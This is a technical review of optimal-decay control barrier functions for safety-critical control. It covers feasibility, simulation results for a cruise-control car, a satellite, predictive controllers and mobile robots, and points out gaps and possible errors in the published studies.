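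They tested the method in simulation on a two-link arm whose hand follows a moving target. When both links turn together about the base, neither the elbow angle nor the safety margin changes. At the boundary, no scalar ω allows this motion. Just inside the boundary, the motion requires a very large scalar ω, and the penalty on ω makes the controller avoid the motion. The ordinary rule, scalar ω and matrix Ω all kept the arm safe in all six combinations of three second-link lengths and two boundaries. The matrix version followed the target most closely and the ordinary rule least closely. The matrix version took 0.137 milliseconds per solve, compared with 0.098 for the scalar one. With a single function h, as in the 2021 paper, the matrix is a single number and this problem doesn't arise.

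### Other routes to lasting feasibility

Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2021), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, let the decay rates vary over time and give them their own dynamics. For relative degree one, their main version reduces to an optimal-decay program with ω kept non-negative. For a higher relative degree m, it adds 2m − 1 decision variables to each program and more weights to tune. Their theorem guarantees a solution if the safety constraint starts to restrict the input before the last moment when the safety requirement and the input limits are compatible. For a car, this means the method works if braking starts in time, which the designer still has to ensure. They suggest using small preferred decay rates to do this, as Xiao and Belta did in 2019. Xiao and Belta later wrote, with Shuo Liu, that adaptive CBFs cannot guarantee feasibility.

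In that later paper, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2023), in *Feasibility-Guaranteed Safety-Critical Control with Applications to Heterogeneous Platoons*, treat the existence of a solution as a second safety requirement. In the notation used here, for relative degree one, they define

$$b_F(x) = \max_{u \in U}\left[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u\right] + \alpha(h(x)),$$

which is non-negative exactly when the original program has a solution, and add a barrier condition to keep it that way. The difficulty is that the new condition can conflict with the input limits in turn. In the car model at 32 m/s and h = 22.3, b_F is zero, and even full braking makes it fall at about 2.9 per second. An earlier version of the method avoided such conflicts by tuning for one particular problem. Liu and colleagues introduce an auxiliary variable to handle general systems, but they assume that the problem is solvable to begin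 with and that the input's effect on the constraint never changes sign. The object on a line breaks the second assumption each time it crosses the centre. They propose to treat such a crossing as a switch between separate problems, provided that the switches are not too frequent.

Like the broader method in the 2019 survey, backup methods such as the one in the 2020 article by Gurriet and his co-authors rely on a fixed evasive manoeuvre. With full braking as the backup, the last column of the table above gives the car's safe states. Liu and colleagues object that these methods need a backup policy or a backup set to be specified in advance, and may make the controller too aggressive or too conservative. For instance, a gentler backup than full braking would rule out states from which the car could in fact stay safe.

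Sreenath also worked on computing the safe states directly. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee, Sreenath and colleagues, 2021) combines barrier functions with reachability analysis, which works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the machine can still avoid them. The calculation includes the input limits and bounded disturbances, and the resulting function can be used in a quadratic program much like a CBF. The calculation usually runs on a grid of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the car's speed and gap need 10,000 grid points. A robot with 23 joints has 46 positions and speeds, and would need 10⁹² points.

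## What the simulations show, in continuous and discrete time

### The cruise-control runs

In 2021, Zeng and colleagues simulated the optimal-decay controller on the car-following model, updating the wheel force 100 times a second. In every run, the following car started 100 metres behind a lead car that held 16 m/s. Its starting speed was 26, 28, 30 or 32 m/s. They ran the CLF-CBF-QP from each speed with and without the decay multiplier, setting ω₀ to 1 and p_ω to 10⁸.

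At 26 and 28 m/s the two controllers behaved the same and ω stayed at 1. At 30 and 32 m/s the original program became infeasible partway through the run, when the brakes reached their limit. The optimal-decay program raised ω at that point and kept returning an input, and the car stayed in the safe set.

A calculation from the paper's model shows that the original controller failed narrowly at 30 m/s. The calculation assumes the car holds that speed until the safety condition first restricts it, at h = 28. From then on, the controller brakes just hard enough to keep ḣ at −0.5h. This would require a peak deceleration of 2.71 m/s², when full braking and drag together provide 2.64 m/s². The program no longer has a solution about 1.5 seconds after the condition takes effect, with the car at 27.4 m/s and h near 13. Full braking from there keeps h above 4. This is the best case for the method because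 the multiplier lets the controller apply that braking.

Four safe runs are weak evidence of safety from other starting states, with other tunings or behind a lead car that brakes. The paper also includes an unsafe run, and a single one is enough to refute a general claim of safety.

### The run that became unsafe

Zeng and colleagues started the car at 32 m/s again and kept ω₀ at 1, but lowered p_ω from 10⁸ to 10². h went negative after about four seconds. They explain that with the smaller penalty, the starting state was no longer in the controller's invariant set.

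The car could have stayed safe from its starting position and speed. With a gap of 100 metres at 32 m/s, h is 42.4, and full braking from the first moment would keep it above 18. (This and the other figures for the run, apart from the four seconds, are calculated from the model.) The car could have held 32 m/s for a full second and then braked in time. With no braking, h would have reached zero in less than three seconds, so the car in the simulation must have braked, but too gently or too late. A low p_ω makes that likely, because while h is still large, raising ω adds little to the program's objective compared with braking. By the time h is small and a high ω carries a large penalty, full braking may no longer be enough.

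The paper doesn't list the input weight H(x) used in these runs, so an engineer can't assume that a penalty of 10² is generally dangerous or that one of 10⁸ is generally safe.

The solver would not have reported a failure either. Theorem 1 fails only at h = 0, and a controller that acts every hundredth of a second will almost never sample the state exactly there. For a car at 25 m/s with h = 0.02, h still falls at 4.28 per second under full braking, so the program has a solution with ω at 428 or higher. One step later h is about −0.023 and the car has left the safe set. But α(h) is now negative, so the program again has a solution, with ω at −375 or lower.

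An engineer who wants an alarm therefore has to monitor h, or watch for ω to grow suddenly and then change sign. The constraint ω ≥ ω₀ that Ong and colleagues add would also make the failure visible. With ω₀ = 1, it requires h to rise once h is negative. The brakes can't achieve this at 25 m/s, so the program would have no solution.

In this model, at speeds between 20 and 30 m/s, the cars are still 36 to 54 metres apart when h reaches zero and the controlled car leaves the safe set. If h were only the distance to an obstacle, reaching zero without warning in the same way would mean a crash.

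### A satellite with unlimited thrust

Ong and colleagues' most realistic test covers the other kind of conflict, where the input loses its effect on h. They simulated a satellite around a small body with a radius of about 310 metres and required it to stay between 1.8 and 2.2 radii from the centre. Midway between those limits, the thrusters have no immediate effect on the usual high-order h, and an ordinary high-order CBF doesn't exist for this constraint. The same loss of effect occurs in the example of the object on a line, when the object is at the line's centre.

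They ran two optimal-decay controllers for two simulated days from the same random starting state. One used the high-order h, and the other used a rectified CBF, which equals the original safety margin except where the satellite approaches a limit too quickly. Both kept the satellite within the band, but the high-order version used smoother and much less aggressive thrust.

The test uses one starting state and no thrust limit, so it illustrates the theorems on a harder system but adds no evidence about saturated actuators. It also doesn't include a run with a conventional controller for comparison.

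### The multiplier in predictive control

Sreenath's group applied the idea in discrete time in the same year, within model predictive control. A predictive controller plans a sequence of inputs over the next N steps, applies the first one, and plans again from the new state. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath had earlier added the discrete-time barrier condition, with a fixed rate γ, to such a controller in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020). They tested it on obstacle avoidance in two dimensions and on a simulated race in which a car overtakes others.

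The fixed rate forces a compromise. A small γ makes the machine react to an obstacle early, but it also leaves fewer states from which the program has a solution. To avoid this, Zeng, Li and Sreenath (2021), in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, multiply the required value of h by a variable ω_k at each predicted step:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge \omega_k(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad \omega_k \ge 0.$$

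In discrete time, a smaller ω_k loosens the condition, which is the reverse of the continuous-time version. At ω_k = 1 the condition is the fixed rule, and a penalty such as P_ω(ω_k − 1)² favours that value. At ω_k = 0 the condition becomes h(x_{k+1}) ≥ 0.

That last requirement is why Theorem 1 does not carry over to discrete time. In continuous time, h can fall at any rate from a state with h > 0 if ω is large enough. In discrete time, the machine must also be inside the safe set at the next step, whatever the value of ω_k. For the car at 32 m/s with h = 1, a tenth of a second of full braking leaves h at about −0.1, so the program has no solution.

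This improves safety because the program fails before the violation. With a longer horizon it fails earlier, as soon as every plan leaves the safe set within the steps where the condition applies. This failure serves as a warning only while the state is inside the safe set. If a disturbance has already pushed h below zero, the right-hand side of the condition is negative, and a large enough ω_k removes the restriction.

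The relaxation also makes the computation harder. The continuous-time program stays quadratic, but a predictive controller multiplies ω_k by values of h at future states, which it is also optimizing. This makes the problem nonlinear even for a linear system with a linear h. To limit the extra computation, the designer can impose the condition on only the first few steps of the plan.

### Which states have a solution

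Any plan that satisfies the fixed rule also satisfies the relaxed one with every ω_k equal to 1, so the relaxed program has a solution wherever the fixed one does. Because ω_k can also be 0, the relaxed program has a solution in the same states as a controller that only requires h ≥ 0 at each step. Those states don't depend on γ; γ only affects which permitted plan the controller chooses.

The experiments confirm this on a triple integrator, a point on a line whose input is jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. Jerk is limited to ±1 m/s³, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the point must stay at x ≤ 0, so h = −x. The researchers sampled states up to 2 metres from the boundary, with the point moving towards it at up to 2 m/s and accelerating towards it at up to 2 m/s². They planned eight steps ahead and tried γ = 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. At every γ, the relaxed program had a solution wherever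 the fixed-rate one did, and at other states too. The set of states where the relaxed program had a solution was the same for all four values. It was also larger than the set for a variant that imposes a fixed rule only once per plan. A separate test with a different h gave the same result against the one-step controller that Agrawal and Sreenath introduced in 2017.

But no controller can keep the point safe from some of these additional states. One sampled state has x = −2, a speed of 2 m/s and no acceleration. Full negative jerk keeps the point inside the safe set for the eight planned steps, ending 0.49 metres from the boundary, so the relaxed program has a solution. By calculation from the model, however, the point is still moving at about 1.7 m/s after those steps and will cross the boundary 1.1 seconds from the start whatever the controller does. The fixed rule with γ = 0.05 excludes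 this state at once, because it requires h to be at least 1.9 after one step and h will be about 1.8. The relaxed program can therefore have a solution at more states without making more of them safe, and in this case the stricter program gave the more useful result.

The paper also reports full runs from one starting state. With γ = 0.05, only the relaxed controller had a solution at the start. The variant with a single fixed condition failed after about five seconds at the three larger values of γ. With the relaxed controller, h generally fell more slowly when γ was smaller, except for a late reversal that the researchers attribute to numerical error.

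The printed starting state, with the point at rest at x = −2 and an acceleration of 1 m/s², does not fit the first of these results. Under full negative jerk from there, the point never uses more than about 3% of its remaining margin in a step, which the 5% rule allows. If the speed were 1 m/s and the acceleration zero, the rule would fail on the second step, so the two values may be swapped in the paper.

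Zeng and colleagues' condition protects the planned states on which they impose it. They hypothesise that repeated planning extends this protection to the whole run, but they don't claim to have proved that the closed loop stays safe. A proof would have to show that if one planning problem is solvable, the next one is too. This property is called recursive feasibility, and they leave it to later work.

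### Moving the barrier to the end of the plan

The design in *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (Dokania and Nakka, 2026) has that property. It only requires the machine to avoid the obstacle itself during the plan, and imposes h ≥ 0 at the final step. Dokania and Nakka choose h so that some permitted input can always keep it non-negative. If a plan exists now, the controller can make a valid plan for the next step by dropping the input it has just applied and adding one at the end that keeps the machine in the safe set. So the program continues to have a solution, provided that the model is exact and the first problem has one.

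They compared the two designs on a wheeled robot near a round obstacle of radius 1 metre. Their h is the distance to the obstacle minus the robot's stopping distance. They tested 10,000 positions for each of two combinations of speed, heading and turning rate.

| Share of positions with a solution | Relaxed condition, any horizon | Final-step condition, 2 steps | Final-step condition, 21 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
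| 1 m/s, not turning | 72.4% | 74.0% | 84.2% |
| 1.5 m/s, turning | 44.4% | 48.2% | 79.7% |

At the longest horizon, the new design cut the number of positions without a solution by factors of 1.74 and 2.73. The relaxed condition gains nothing from a longer horizon because it requires the robot to reach h ≥ 0 after the first step, and this h guarantees that the robot can then stay there. In a tracking test, the reference path circled 0.1 metres from the obstacle at 0.69 m/s, which gives h = −0.14. The new controller followed the path, while the relaxed one stayed too far out or moved too slowly.

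Dokania and Nakka set every ω_k to zero when counting positions, reasoning that the penalty doesn't affect whether a solution exists. This is correct where h is non-negative. Where h is already negative, the published program could use a large ω_k to find a solution even inside the obstacle, though that solution would be worthless. Their figures therefore describe a stricter and more sensible controller than the one from 2021. The comparison also doesn't measure crashes. With a well-chosen h, both designs can stay safe, but the new one can also reach states that h rules out unnecessarily.

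### Failure rates in an outside comparison

Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) used optimal decay as a baseline for their own method in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. They ran 100 simulated trials per system, in which a robot with limited inputs had to reach a goal among obstacles. A trial counted as a failure if the robot collided or the optimization program became unsolvable before the robot reached the goal.

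| System | Slow fixed decay | Fast fixed decay | Optimal decay, QP | Optimal decay, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot (unicycle) | 0% | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 1% | 4% | 9% | 4% |
| Quadrotor in 3D | 0% | 21% | not tested | 0% |
| Car-like robot, moving obstacles | 0% | 84% | 21% | not tested |

The QP version also brought the wheeled robot to its goal in only 36% of trials and the planar quadrotor in none, so many robots that avoided failure never reached the goal. The predictive version reached the goal in every trial that didn't fail.

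For the first three systems, the fixed-decay controllers plan ahead but the QP version does not, so the equal rates of 39% don't isolate the multiplier's effect. The car-like robot allows a fairer comparison because its fixed-decay controllers are also QPs. There, the slow fixed rule reached the goal in 85% of trials and never failed, while optimal decay reached it in 79% and failed in 21%. But the slow rule's successful trials took almost four times as long, averaging 19.9 seconds against 5.2 for optimal decay.

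Among the predictive controllers, optimal decay was 2% to 8% faster than the slow fixed rule. It had three more failures in 100 trials on the planar quadrotor, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Planning ahead seems to have mattered much more than being able to change the decay rate.

Some of the failures may not come from the method as published. For constraints of relative degree two, Kim and colleagues let the program optimise both decay coefficients, whereas the 2021 program and Ong and colleagues' version scale only the outer one, which leaves h fixed. Changing the inner coefficient changes h, and therefore the set that the controller protects. Kim and colleagues also don't report the penalty weights they used, although the cruise-control runs show that the penalty alone can determine whether a run is safe. Their failure rate counts both collisions and programs that have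 no solution, although optimal decay is supposed to affect these two outcomes differently.

Their own method uses neural networks, trained in advance, to predict whether a candidate decay rate will keep the robot safe for a limited time ahead. Among the rates predicted to be safe, it applies the one expected to minimize the time the robot spends moving too slowly towards its goal. It never failed in trials on the first three systems and failed in 1% of trials on the car-like robot. It brought the wheeled robot to its goal in 10.8 seconds on average, compared with 29.2 seconds for predictive optimal decay.

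### From simulation to hardware

None of these tests of optimal decay ran on a physical machine. The group's 2021 paper on predictive control leaves mobile robots to future work, where the controller would have to handle model error, disturbances and noise. Kim and colleagues add two more difficulties: sensing errors and the time the computer takes to solve each problem.

Such errors can matter even in a run that seems to have a comfortable safety margin. In the 30 m/s example, full braking from the point where the original program fails keeps h above 4. If a wet road reduced the braking force by a quarter from that point on, h would fall to about −2, and the optimal-decay program would still return solutions.
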